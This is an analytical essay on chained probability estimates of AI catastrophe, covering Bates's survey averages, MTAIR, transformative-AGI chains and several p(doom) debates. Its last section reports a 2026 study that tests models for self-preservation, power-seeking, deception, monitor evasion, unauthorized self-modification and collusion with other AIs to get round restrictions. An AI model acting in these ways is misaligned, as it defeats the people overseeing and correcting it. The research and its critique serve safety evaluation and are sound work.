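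Bates lists three features that make a problem suitable for the 2018 method: the answer is a product of conditional probabilities, people are uncertain about them by orders of magnitude, and one outcome is enormously different from all the rest. Ranges made such a difference to the Fermi paradox because there are also a large number of planets, which the list leaves out. In the 2018 paper's toy example, the chance that a civilization arises around one particular star is one in a billion, whether the nine factors are fixed or uncertain. The ranges change only the chance that none of 100 billion stars has a civilization, which rises from practically zero to 21%.

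In the house example, the chance of a fire in the coming year is 10%, with or without the builder's information about Smith. Over five years, an owner who treats each year as a separate 10% risk would put the chance of at least one fire at 41%. An owner who knows that Smith built some of the houses but not most, and doesn't know whether this is one of them, should put it at 22%, because the fires will be concentrated in Smith's houses. Uncertainty about a shared cause makes at least one occurrence less likely when there are many attempts, but makes no difference when there is only one.

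Ted Sanders, who had also entered the contest, made the same distinction in the comments under Schukraft's announcement. He thought dissolving the Fermi paradox this way made "perfect sense", but at first he saw almost no sense in applying the method to a probability and suspected "a sleight of hand". After rereading the essay, he withdrew part of this criticism because Bates was combining different people's opinions, not dividing one probability into arbitrary pieces.

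The arithmetic used for the galaxy might apply to AI in one case, where people build many AGIs. Bates's model assumes that only one is ever built, or at least that only the most dangerous one matters, and he names this as a weakness. If each AGI had its own chance of causing a catastrophe, shared uncertainty about how hard they are to control would make at least one catastrophe less likely than if the risks were separate. But having many AGIs would also make a catastrophe more likely than having one, so this can't justify a figure of 1.6% for a single chain.

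### Where 18.7% and 1.6% come from

If uncertainty in independent factors can't lower the mean, something else must explain the fall from 18.7% to 1.6%. Bates's table labels its figures simply as averages, but in the comments he confirmed that each is a geometric mean of odds and that multiplying the six gives the 18.7%. He called changing method halfway through the table "a tiny bit naughty".

Another commenter had worked out that the simulation wasn't needed to find the mean, and asked him to redo the calculation with arithmetic means. The product was 9.74%, almost identical to the 9.65% mean of his 5,000 resampled products, as the rule predicts. He attributed the small difference to missing answers.

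The published figures fit into one table.

| What goes into the average | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to each step, averaged before multiplying | 9.74% | 18.7% |
| 5,000 products that mix different people's answers | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Each person's own six answers, multiplied together | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Direct answers about the overall risk | not reported | 23.2% |

Averaging before or after multiplying gives the same result with the mean, but with the geometric mean of odds the two results differ more than tenfold, from the same answers. Most answers to the individual steps are high, and the ones near 100% pull this average up. In Bates's example of 50%, 99% and 99.99%, the mean is 83% and the geometric mean of odds is 99%. After six answers are multiplied, most of the results are low, and the ones near 0% pull the average down. The two-step example shows a smaller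 version of this effect, with 25% from averaging before multiplying and 12.5% from averaging after.

The essay's comparison of 18.7% "with no uncertainty" and 1.6% with it is therefore misleading, because uncertainty alone lowers the figure only from 9.74% to 9.65%.

The simulated worlds also imply that 1.6% is too low. The risk is above 35% in 7.6% of them, so these worlds alone contribute more than 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7%, to the overall probability. A commenter pointed this out and asked Bates whether he rejected the respondents' answers or accepted that the risk was well above 1.6%. Bates rejected the answers, arguing that people had given single numbers for uncertain quantities, and that the low-end uncertainty compounds while the high end is "neutered". His claim about compounding is true of the typical product but false of the mean, as the chains of 20s and 100s show.

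The fund's 15% was a betting probability, so the choice between the two averages mattered for the contest. The fund didn't regard a move to anywhere between 7% and 35% as a major change. The mean of 9.65% is inside that range, and the other average, 1.6%, is far below it.

### Aida, Bjorn and mixed answers

The mean of 9.65% also has a problem, because it depends on treating the steps as independent. One commenter gave the example of two forecasters, Aida and Bjorn, whom we trust equally. Aida gives each of six steps 10%, for a total of one in a million. Bjorn gives each step 99%, for a total of about 94%. The commenter compared two ways of combining their forecasts, which give 47% and 0.4%.

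The 0.4% is the geometric mean of the odds of their two totals. It doesn't yet include the effect of mixing their answers, which we can calculate separately:

| | Each person's answers kept together | Answers mixed at random |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 47% | 2.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Aida and Bjorn disagree in the same direction six times, so they probably have different pictures of how AI works, and one picture is likely to be better throughout. Mixing their answers instead assumes that Aida is probably right about some steps and Bjorn about the others. If the first step happens, it favors Bjorn, who called it nearly certain, over Aida, who gave it 10%. The odds that Bjorn has the better picture go from even to about ten to one, and the probability of the second step should rise from 55% to 91%. Drawing the second answer at random ignores this. Yudkowsky found the same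 failure to update in Silver's six stages, but here it comes from the simulation and would occur even if every respondent had answered the conditional questions perfectly.

Bates called this "unquestionably the strongest argument" against using the method for AI risk. He still thought 0.4% summarized Aida and Bjorn better than 47%, since the mean barely distinguishes Aida's one in a million from about 1%. That is true, but it hardly matters to someone deciding how to bet, because raising Aida's total from one in a million to 1% would move the mean only from 47.1% to 47.6%.

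He also tested whether his respondents' answers were correlated, as in the example of Aida and Bjorn. The correlations were stronger than chance would produce, but they mostly involved the alignment step, and he thought his results would still hold. One commenter objected that he should have correlated the logarithms of the probabilities, because the model multiplies them.

A simpler test is to multiply each respondent's own six answers and compare the results with the mixed ones. If the answers to different steps were unrelated, the two sets would look the same. A commenter suggested this, and Bates reported that keeping the answers together raised the geometric mean of odds from 1.6% to 2.3% and the mean from 9.65% to 17.3%. Some of the gap may come from missing answers. Bates thought mixing might be lowering the result by about half, and didn't consider an error of that size fatal when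 the uncertainty covers orders of magnitude. But the correction nearly doubles the mean, taking it past the fund's 15%.

His counts of low answers show how mixing does this. Ten of the 42 people gave at least one answer below 10%, for a total of 19 such answers. When each person's answers stay together, 24% of the chains contain a low answer. Mixing raises this to at least 37%, assuming everyone answered all six questions, because it can spread one person's low answers over several chains.

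Removing the extreme answers also changes the headline estimate a great deal. When a commenter asked about outliers, Bates dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each step, and the geometric mean of odds rose to around 7%. After that, only the containment step still had answers spread over more than an order of magnitude. He acknowledged this as an important limitation he had overlooked.

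Keeping each person's answers together isn't necessarily right either. The commenter who proposed the test pointed out that it depends on why those answers are related. Mixing answers from different people removes some bias if pessimists give high numbers to everything out of temperament, but it loses information if the steps depend on common facts, such as how fast AI improves. The survey results don't show which explanation is correct, but Carlsmith and Soares traced part of their own disagreement to a common fact of this kind.

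### Direct answers and products

Bates took it as a good sign that people's direct estimates of the overall risk (23.2%) were close to the product of the steps (18.7%). But the 18.7% is a product of six group averages, so it doesn't show whether each person's answers were consistent. If everyone's direct estimate had equalled the product of their own steps, the last two rows of the table of averages would match, but they are 2.3% and 23.2%.

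The same people therefore seem to have given direct estimates with odds more than ten times as high, on average, as their own steps implied. Part of this comes from how Bates cleaned the data. He changed answers of 0% to 1% so that he could convert them to odds, which keeps direct answers from falling below 1%, but a product of six small numbers can still be lower. A few people with very small products would also have a large effect on this kind of average. Still, the gap is in the same direction as the one among Carlsmith's reviewers, and much larger. Splitting the question into six may have pushed the answers down, or people may have overestimated the whole when asked about it directly, but the survey doesn't show which.

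### Which average to use

Much of the argument in the comments on the essay was about whether the mean or the geometric mean of odds is the right average. The two averages suit different purposes.

The geometric mean of odds is a respectable choice for pooling several people's forecasts. Jaime Sevilla, who defended it in the thread under Schukraft's announcement, says it has performed best in practice at predicting complex events, on both of the usual scoring rules. Critics objected that a single forecast of 0% can make this average zero. Sevilla replied that one alarmed person can dominate the arithmetic mean in much the same way. He thought it safe to ignore anyone who says 0%, and suggested pulling the most extreme 5% of answers at each end in towards the rest.

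Even so, Sevilla thought that Bates had applied it in the wrong place. He called the assumption of independence between steps the core problem, and said that Bates should have calculated each person's total first and then averaged the totals. For this survey, that gives 2.3% if the totals are products of the step estimates and 23.2% if they are direct answers, so a tenfold gap remains even with the right pooling rule. Sevilla also doubted that a poll of this kind is strong evidence. He had written elsewhere that the mean is the better choice for combining models with mutually exclusive assumptions, which is a fair description of Aida and Bjorn.

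Someone **placing a bet** under their own uncertainty needs the mean. A commenter who worked at the FTX Foundation gave an example with two coins. Coin A is fair. Coin B lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and nobody knows which. A player who presses a button wins $80 if both coins land heads and loses $20 otherwise. The chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, with a mean of 25%, so pressing the button gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds is about 9%, which would make the same bet look like an average loss of $11. Anyone who could play many times, with a fresh coin B each time, would see that 25% is right. (The commenter gave the second figure as 9.85%, which is the odds before converting them back to a probability.)

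Bates answered that he saw no principled reason to prefer one average to the other, and that both summarized a distribution that mattered more. He had written in the essay that a shop that learned people have 1.97 legs on average would sell no trousers made to that measurement. The comparison works for a shop because it can fit each customer separately. A funder who has to commit money before knowing how dangerous AI is must make one decision to cover every possible level of risk, so the mean is the relevant number. Zach Stein-Perlman, another participant in the later thread, accordingly thought that the headline figure should have been the mean, 9.7%.

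Bates is right that a single average isn't enough for **deciding what to investigate**. The Smith houses show why a spread of risks can make information valuable. But the spread has to describe facts that someone could discover, and a spread of survey answers may not. Suppose one respondent is sure that survival depends on something like a coin toss in 2040. Another thinks alignment is equally likely to be very easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or very hard, with a 1% chance. Both will answer 50%, even though research could be worth a great deal to the second and nothing to the first. Bates's survey couldn't distinguish them because it asked for single numbers, and some respondents told him that they couldn't express their real views that way.

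The commenter with the two coins added that it matters which part of the uncertainty a funder can influence. If three quarters of experts think alignment will fail and a quarter think it will succeed, the difficulty may be a fixed fact about the technology, in which case money might change little. Or the experts may be guessing whether AGI will be available to everyone or only to well-resourced developers with safety teams, which policy could affect. Half of Bates's worlds have a risk below 3%, but these worlds are mixed sets of opinions, so it doesn't follow that we have an even chance of living in a world with a risk that low.

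Bates's most useful result for a funder, which doesn't depend on the simulation, is how much the groups differ on whether a dangerous AGI would go on to disempower humanity. The experts put the chance at 76%, and the figure for everyone else works out at about 46%. This gap explains a little over half of the difference between the groups' overall estimates, rather than almost all of it as Bates says. Putting the experts' figure for that step into the full survey's chain raises the product from 18.7% to 25%, while the experts' own product is 29.6%. The step is still the largest single difference between the groups, and it is also the one on which the superforecasters later disagreed most with Carlsmith.

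## AI risk chains from 2023 to 2026

Bates's commenters had to redo his calculations by hand to see how his ranges affected the result. In 2023 a project called Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) put Carlsmith's six premises into an interactive model. Users can set the six probabilities with sliders or select those of Carlsmith or any of his reviewers, and the model multiplies them.

Users can give more weight to the reviewers they trust, or the model can fit a curve to the reviewers' answers on each premise, so that a premise they disagreed about gets a wide range. With these curves, half of the estimates of catastrophe are below 1% and a tenth are above 15%.

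The modellers also widened the ranges around Carlsmith's own numbers. The median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, much as in Bates's essay, while the mean hardly changed. They called the apparent gain in safety an illusion, because the probability of a single event is the mean, not the median. They also pointed out that if humanity survives only when several things all go right, wider ranges raise the median risk.

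Take the earlier example of two independent steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%.

| What requires both steps | Risk with 50% for each step | Median risk with ranges | Mean risk with ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 25% | 9% | 25% |
| Survival | 75% | 91% | 75% |

The ranges move the median by 16 points, and the direction depends only on which outcome requires everything on the list to hold. But the gap between 25% and 75% is a real disagreement that more work on the ranges will not settle.

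Researchers who discussed the model at a workshop agreed with Soares that Carlsmith's chain leaned towards optimism, but they didn't want to replace it with one like Soares's, in which survival needs everything to go well. The modellers agreed that people should be unsure which kind of chain is right. Listing the conditions for survival makes sense if many developers are building dangerous systems and any one of them could cause the disaster, while listing the conditions for catastrophe makes sense if people can muddle through, as they have with earlier dangers. The model contains only Carlsmith's chain, so users can't try a mixture of the two.

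The workshop also found scenarios that fit the six premises badly. An AI that gained power slowly and legally might never do $1 trillion of damage in the process. And even if alignment is difficult, some AIs might still be aligned, so anyone estimating the later steps has to consider whether those AIs would help defend against the misaligned ones.

The model has a separate entry for the **outside view**, an estimate based on how similar cases turned out rather than on the chain. The suggested comparisons include species that met a more intelligent competitor, past predictions of human extinction, and the record of long-range forecasts. The user turns these into a number and decides how much weight to give it. At equal weights, which the workshop favoured, an outside view of 1% would lower Carlsmith's 5% to 3%. Choosing the comparison takes as much judgement as estimating the six premises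 did, because the displaced species point to a high risk and the failed predictions of extinction to a low one.

### When the early steps come true

In 2021, Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that APS systems (capable AI that plans and understands power) would become feasible by 2070, and an 80% chance that there would be strong incentives to build them. If both premises are now true, his other four probabilities multiply to 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or 9.9%. Treating both premises as true has very different effects on other people's estimates.

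| Whose numbers | Product of all six | Product with the first two set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (medians) | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Wallace (no figure for the last premise) | 1.7% | 21% |
| Engineer | 2.3% | 5% |
| Carlsmith | 5.1% | 9.9% |
| Lifland | 30% | 51% |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 63% |

Wallace's risk rises more than tenfold, because his estimate was low mostly due to the 10% he gave to timelines. The superforecasters already expected such systems, so the systems' arrival barely changes their total. Two people who both said 2% in 2021 can now be at 21% and 5% without changing their other estimates.

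The evidence for the capability premise is strong. Carlsmith's list of tasks that bring real power included scientific research and hacking. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026), the blogger Liam Robins cites a large improvement in AI agents since mid-2025 and AI-driven breakthroughs in mathematics and computer science. In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in June the US government temporarily restricted access to two Anthropic models because it feared that foreign adversaries would use them for cyberattacks.

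The evidence on strategic awareness is weaker. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that models still struggle with complex, real-world tasks. It cites attempts to measure this, including a real café and a shop where AI managers have to handle staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Under Carlsmith's definition, an AI needs a fairly accurate picture of what would follow from gaining power over people, but it doesn't need to be good at everything. The incentives premise looks met, and the timelines premise mostly met. So 10% is a reasonable update, but slightly too high if the other credences stay fixed.

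One critic on a forum described Carlsmith's 80% as the chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI, an estimate that would look absurdly low now. Another participant pointed out that the 80% was for *strong incentives* to build APS systems, a much narrower category than agentic AI, and the critic accepted the correction.

A third participant thought even the corrected claim was obviously true and offered to bet on it, with more than $1 billion of annual spending as the test. The person who had made the correction gave it a 90% probability, later perhaps 95%, because a different kind of AI might prove more competitive by the time APS systems were feasible. The report sets no threshold for "strong", so part of the dispute is about what the word means. The dispute also shows that readers can easily mistake an old factor for a bad prediction.

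Setting two premises to 1 may also require revising the other four. Carlsmith gave those credences on the assumption that APS systems would arrive at some point before 2070, averaging over early and late arrivals. An arrival in the 2020s gives researchers less time to solve alignment first and leaves four more decades for something to go wrong before 2070. But the first public failures have come while AI is still controllable, and he expected people to learn from those. The multiplication doesn't show whether his credences should rise or fall. Silver's forecast had the same problem after Trump's fourth stage.

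### Ten conditions for arrival

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest, uses a longer chain than Carlsmith's to estimate the probability that AI will be able to do nearly all human work at human cost or less by 2043. The chain ends when such AI arrives and does not include a catastrophe. Its standard for AI is also much higher than Carlsmith's, so someone can believe that APS systems already exist and still expect AI that meets this standard to be decades away.

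| Condition, given the ones above it | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| The equivalent of one person costs under $25 an hour to run | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.7% |
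| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% | 0.7% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

Ten factors that multiply to 0.4% have a geometric mean of about 58%. None looks extreme by itself. Halving the chance of failure at every step would raise the result thirtyfold, to 12%. In the forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, one of its authors said it was "precisely our uncertainty about the future which leads to a small product". He thought his critics were the confident ones, since they had to be nearly sure of many things at once.

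His main critic there called the chain "unreasonably conjunctive", since better algorithms can make up for expensive chips, and a clever enough AI can work with mediocre robots. The critic compared the estimate to giving a 1 in 32 chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above average, on the grounds that all five would have to be above average. The right answer is 1 in 2, because a high value can offset a low one. The author replied that his probabilities were conditional, and that he would have given much lower figures for some steps without assuming the earlier successes. This addresses correlation between the steps, but not trade-offs. If the running cost can be higher when the robots are cheaper, no fixed threshold for either is strictly necessary, and the chain leaves out combinations that miss one threshold and still succeed.

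The critic withdrew part of his critique because the paper's estimate of running costs does cover algorithms far more efficient than the brain.

They also argued about what it means to avoid derailment. A war makes AGI harder to build but not impossible, so the critic wanted to add up delays instead of multiplying by 70%. The author replied that 70% was the chance that no war would delay AGI past 2043, and that most wars wouldn't. He added that his other estimates put AGI, if it came at all, near the end of the period, so even a short delay could make it miss the deadline. The first five steps therefore have to mean "would happen in time if nothing interrupted". The chain is coherent on that reading, and all five kinds of derailment together lower the answer only from 1.1% to 0.4%.

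By the end they agreed that their biggest disagreement was over how much AI would speed up its own development. If AI takes over research, success with the algorithms increases the chances of cheap computing, good robots and more chips. Setting each of those three probabilities to 80%, with the others unchanged, would raise the combined probability from 0.4% to 4.6%.

### The ten conditions in December 2026

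With 16 years left, most of the ten conditions are still open. The progress Robins describes makes the condition on algorithms look more likely to be met than it did in 2023, but because of the trouble with messy real-world work, nobody can say it has been met. Treating it as certain would give a result of only 0.7%, and treating fast learning as certain too would give 1.7%. The estimate stays low even with a lot of progress in software because so much of the doubt is about costs, machinery and politics.

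The passage of time has changed the estimate only slightly. No war, pandemic or depression has stopped AI development since 2023. If the risk from all three was spread evenly over the forecast period, this raises the combined probability that none of them does so from 60% to about 66%, and the total from 0.40% to 0.44%.

Regulation could move the estimate the other way. Besides the American restrictions in June, Robins reports a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including company leaders, asked the US government to help "deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". Given these events, a 30% chance of derailment by regulation doesn't look excessive.

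The AI-driven breakthroughs in computer science matter more for the structure of the estimate than for any one factor, because they support the critic's view that AI will help with the remaining steps. The forecast of a 0.4% chance by 2043 therefore now looks too low. Nothing so far refutes it, but such a forecast would have been hard to refute by 2026 anyway.

### The exchange over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

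In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book arguing that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, would kill everyone if anyone built it with present methods. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and listed five ways humanity might avoid this outcome.

| Way out, if the earlier ones fail | Chance that it works | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
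| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better alignment methods in time | 70% | 8.1% |
| A frightening near miss leads people to shut AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI can't defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

So the risk is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. He called this risk insane, meaning that no sane world would accept it, and wanted much more work on alignment, but he disagreed with the authors' near-certainty.

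Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, replied that the review had committed the multiple-stage fallacy. Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated this objection, writing, "I'm explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages." He thought the comparison with Silver failed because a candidate who wins three stages will probably win the rest, while a misaligned AI that gives no warning might still be unable to kill everyone. He added that people often make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply at all.

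Harms answered that calling a probability conditional doesn't make it conditional. His best evidence is in the reasons given for the third stage. That stage assumes ordinary training has already failed, yet several of the reasons for optimism involve directing an AI's drives through more training of the same kind. Someone who had accepted the failure would have dropped those reasons. Harms would rather merge the two alignment stages into a single 91%. The product stays the same, but "we will solve alignment in time, with 91% probability" sounds much bolder than two separate estimates of 70%.

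A simple example shows how much this could matter. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, with each approach having a 95% chance of working, or hard, with each having a 45% chance. Each approach then has a 70% chance overall. But if ordinary training fails, alignment is probably hard, and the chance that better methods succeed drops to 49%. This raises the final risk from 2.6% to 4.4%. Bentham's Bulldog could reply that his 70% already allowed for this. In that case, he must think better methods would have more than a 70% chance if nobody had yet seen ordinary training fail.

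Harms had a similar complaint about the near miss. He argued that it requires the AI to be frightening and people to notice, unite against it, win, and then keep a ban in place more or less permanently. If each of these five conditions has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is 33%, well short of 60%. He took the 80% from the review, which used it to show how quickly a chain of likely steps becomes unlikely. He was applying the method he criticized to survival, and his version has the same weakness, since a temporary ban might be enough.

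He also listed routes to disaster outside the five stages:

- People might use an obedient AI to kill everyone. Bentham's Bulldog had put other AI-related routes to extinction or permanent disempowerment at about 8%, outside the 2.6%.
- One rogue system might win even if nearly all the others were aligned.
- Humans might gradually lose out to AI in the economy without any attack.

There may also be unlisted ways to avoid catastrophe. Bentham's Bulldog considered adding a stage for those he hadn't thought of, but decided against it.

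Bentham's Bulldog and Harms disagreed most sharply about the outside view. Bentham's Bulldog argued that since informed people disagree about each step, anyone who takes the outside view on each will get a low total. He noted that a person who finds the whole subject too hard and assigns 50% to each of the five steps gets 3.1%, close to his own figure. Harms called this a nonsense move and applied the same reasoning to survival. To get through a century with superintelligence, humanity must survive 2026, then 2027, and so on. Someone who knows nothing about 2093 might think 99% a reasonable chance of surviving that year. With a 1% risk every year, the chance of not surviving the full hundred years is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%.

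The example shows that a modest-sounding guess can produce either a tiny risk or an enormous one, depending on the list. The mistake is again a failure to update. If there is a 10% chance that the AI carries a 10% risk every year, and otherwise it carries none, the risk is 1% in the first year but only 10% over the century, because each year of survival makes it more likely that the AI is harmless. Harms is right that the outside view should be applied to the whole question, not to each piece of it. That removes one of the reasons for believing the 2.6% figure, though it doesn't make the figure wrong.

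Harms spent much of his reply to Bentham's Bulldog attacking reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method based on people's ratings of an AI's answers. A commenter defended Bentham's Bulldog on this point, saying that the review used the name as shorthand for current methods in general, which now go beyond it. Harms added a note conceding that, if so, much of that section's argument might fail.

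He finally proposed keeping just two stages: people might not build superintelligence, and if they do, it might be fine. With the numbers in the review, the risk if people do build it is 2.9%. Harms thinks anyone who puts that risk below 5% is overconfident or uninformed. Using two stages makes the disagreement easier to see, but it hides that the disagreement is mostly about how well current training works.

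### An estimate that rose from 3% to 17%

In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Robins (2025) used a separate chain and reached nearly the same answer as Bentham's Bulldog. He worked through eleven claims, taken from the podcaster Liron Shapira, that would each undercut the case for AI catastrophe. His answers gave a risk of 30.63%. He then multiplied by 0.75 because past prophecies of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters weren't worried, and by 0.6 because AI developers and governments seemed calm. These three adjustments multiply to 0.09, so he would have reported a risk of 9% even if his chain had made catastrophe certain.

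He called these adjustments Bayes factors, but a Bayes factor multiplies the odds, not the probability. Multiplying the odds gives 3.8%. This error affects the result much less than the choice of the three numbers does. Robins's views also weren't very settled, and his estimate rose from 3% to 8% during a recorded debate with Shapira, *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*.

By August 2026 his estimate had risen to 17.42%. In a later version of the 2025 estimate, his chain had given 37.5%, which his adjustments lowered to 3.38%. The chain now gave 42.22%, and he dropped the adjustments, which he now considered completely wrong. He took a weighted average instead, with 60% on the superforecasters' median of 0.88% for 2050 and 40% on his own 42.22%. If he had kept the old adjustments, a year of new evidence would have raised his estimate only from 3.38% to 3.8%. The rest of the increase came from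 the change of method, as he says himself.

The superforecasters' median estimate is for an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity, which differs slightly from his question. He had reason to trust them less than before, because they had given a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did. He admits that the 60% is largely arbitrary.

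### Models with measurements in them

The factors in all these chains came from judgement. Two projects have tried to tie individual steps to tests of actual AI systems.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without AI from historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review, then estimates how much AI adds. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this approach to attacks such as ransomware. Experts estimate the chance that each step of an attack succeeds if the previous step did, given the hardest task an AI agent can complete on a standard hacking test. A Bayesian network, a model in which each probability depends on the variables that feed into it, then combines these estimates.

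A capable AI tends to do well at every step of an attack, just as a strong candidate does at every stage of an election. Including the test score in the model accounts for some of this correlation, so forecasters don't have to imagine that part. Carlsmith had recommended making hidden facts of this kind into steps of their own. However, estimates of ransomware risk can start from past attacks, while loss of control over AI has no comparable record.

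Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, took on that harder case. They multiply three scores:

- **Misaligned motive** covers five tendencies, including self-preservation, power-seeking and telling people what they want to hear.
- **Harm-enabling capability** covers working autonomously, hacking, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
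- **Monitoring evasion** covers five abilities, including deception, hiding what it can do, and sabotaging controls.

They measured these 13 aspects with 29 tasks, mostly from existing tests. They multiply the three factors because they think loss of control needs all three together. If one AI scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, and another scores 0.5 on each, the first has the higher average. But its product is 0.064 and the second's is 0.125, so their model ranks the second as more dangerous.

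Huang and colleagues tested whether the score predicts failures by running 20 variations on each of 20 scenarios, or 400 cases in all, in closed test environments. The scenarios involve an AI altering itself without permission, undermining rival agents, pursuing a hidden goal, or working with other AIs to get round restrictions. An older model, GPT-4.1, served as the monitor and read the record of each run after it finished. A case counted as a failure only if the AI completed the harmful task and the monitor missed it.

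Across 13 models, the correlation between a model's score and its average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Predicting which scenarios a given model would fail was harder, with a correlation of 0.57 across all models and scenarios. Capability alone didn't explain the results. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini failed more often, and the difference was mainly in evading the monitor. Alibaba's Qwen models that reason before answering were more capable than the versions that don't, and also scored higher on misaligned motives.

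This improves on asking people for six numbers, because someone else can repeat the tests and get a different answer. But the correlation of 0.84 comes from only 13 models, so a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. The design also made some correlation likely, since a failure requires the AI to carry out a harmful task and fool a monitor, and two of the three scores measure abilities of that kind. Even a high correlation doesn't show that multiplying the scores was the right choice, because adding them might predict failures about as well.

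The score is relevant to Carlsmith's third and fourth premises, about whether AI systems seek power in unintended ways and do serious damage, but the tests provide no way to convert it into a probability. His fifth premise is that the damage would grow until humanity had permanently lost control. That depends on how governments, companies and other AIs respond, and a closed test environment contains none of them.
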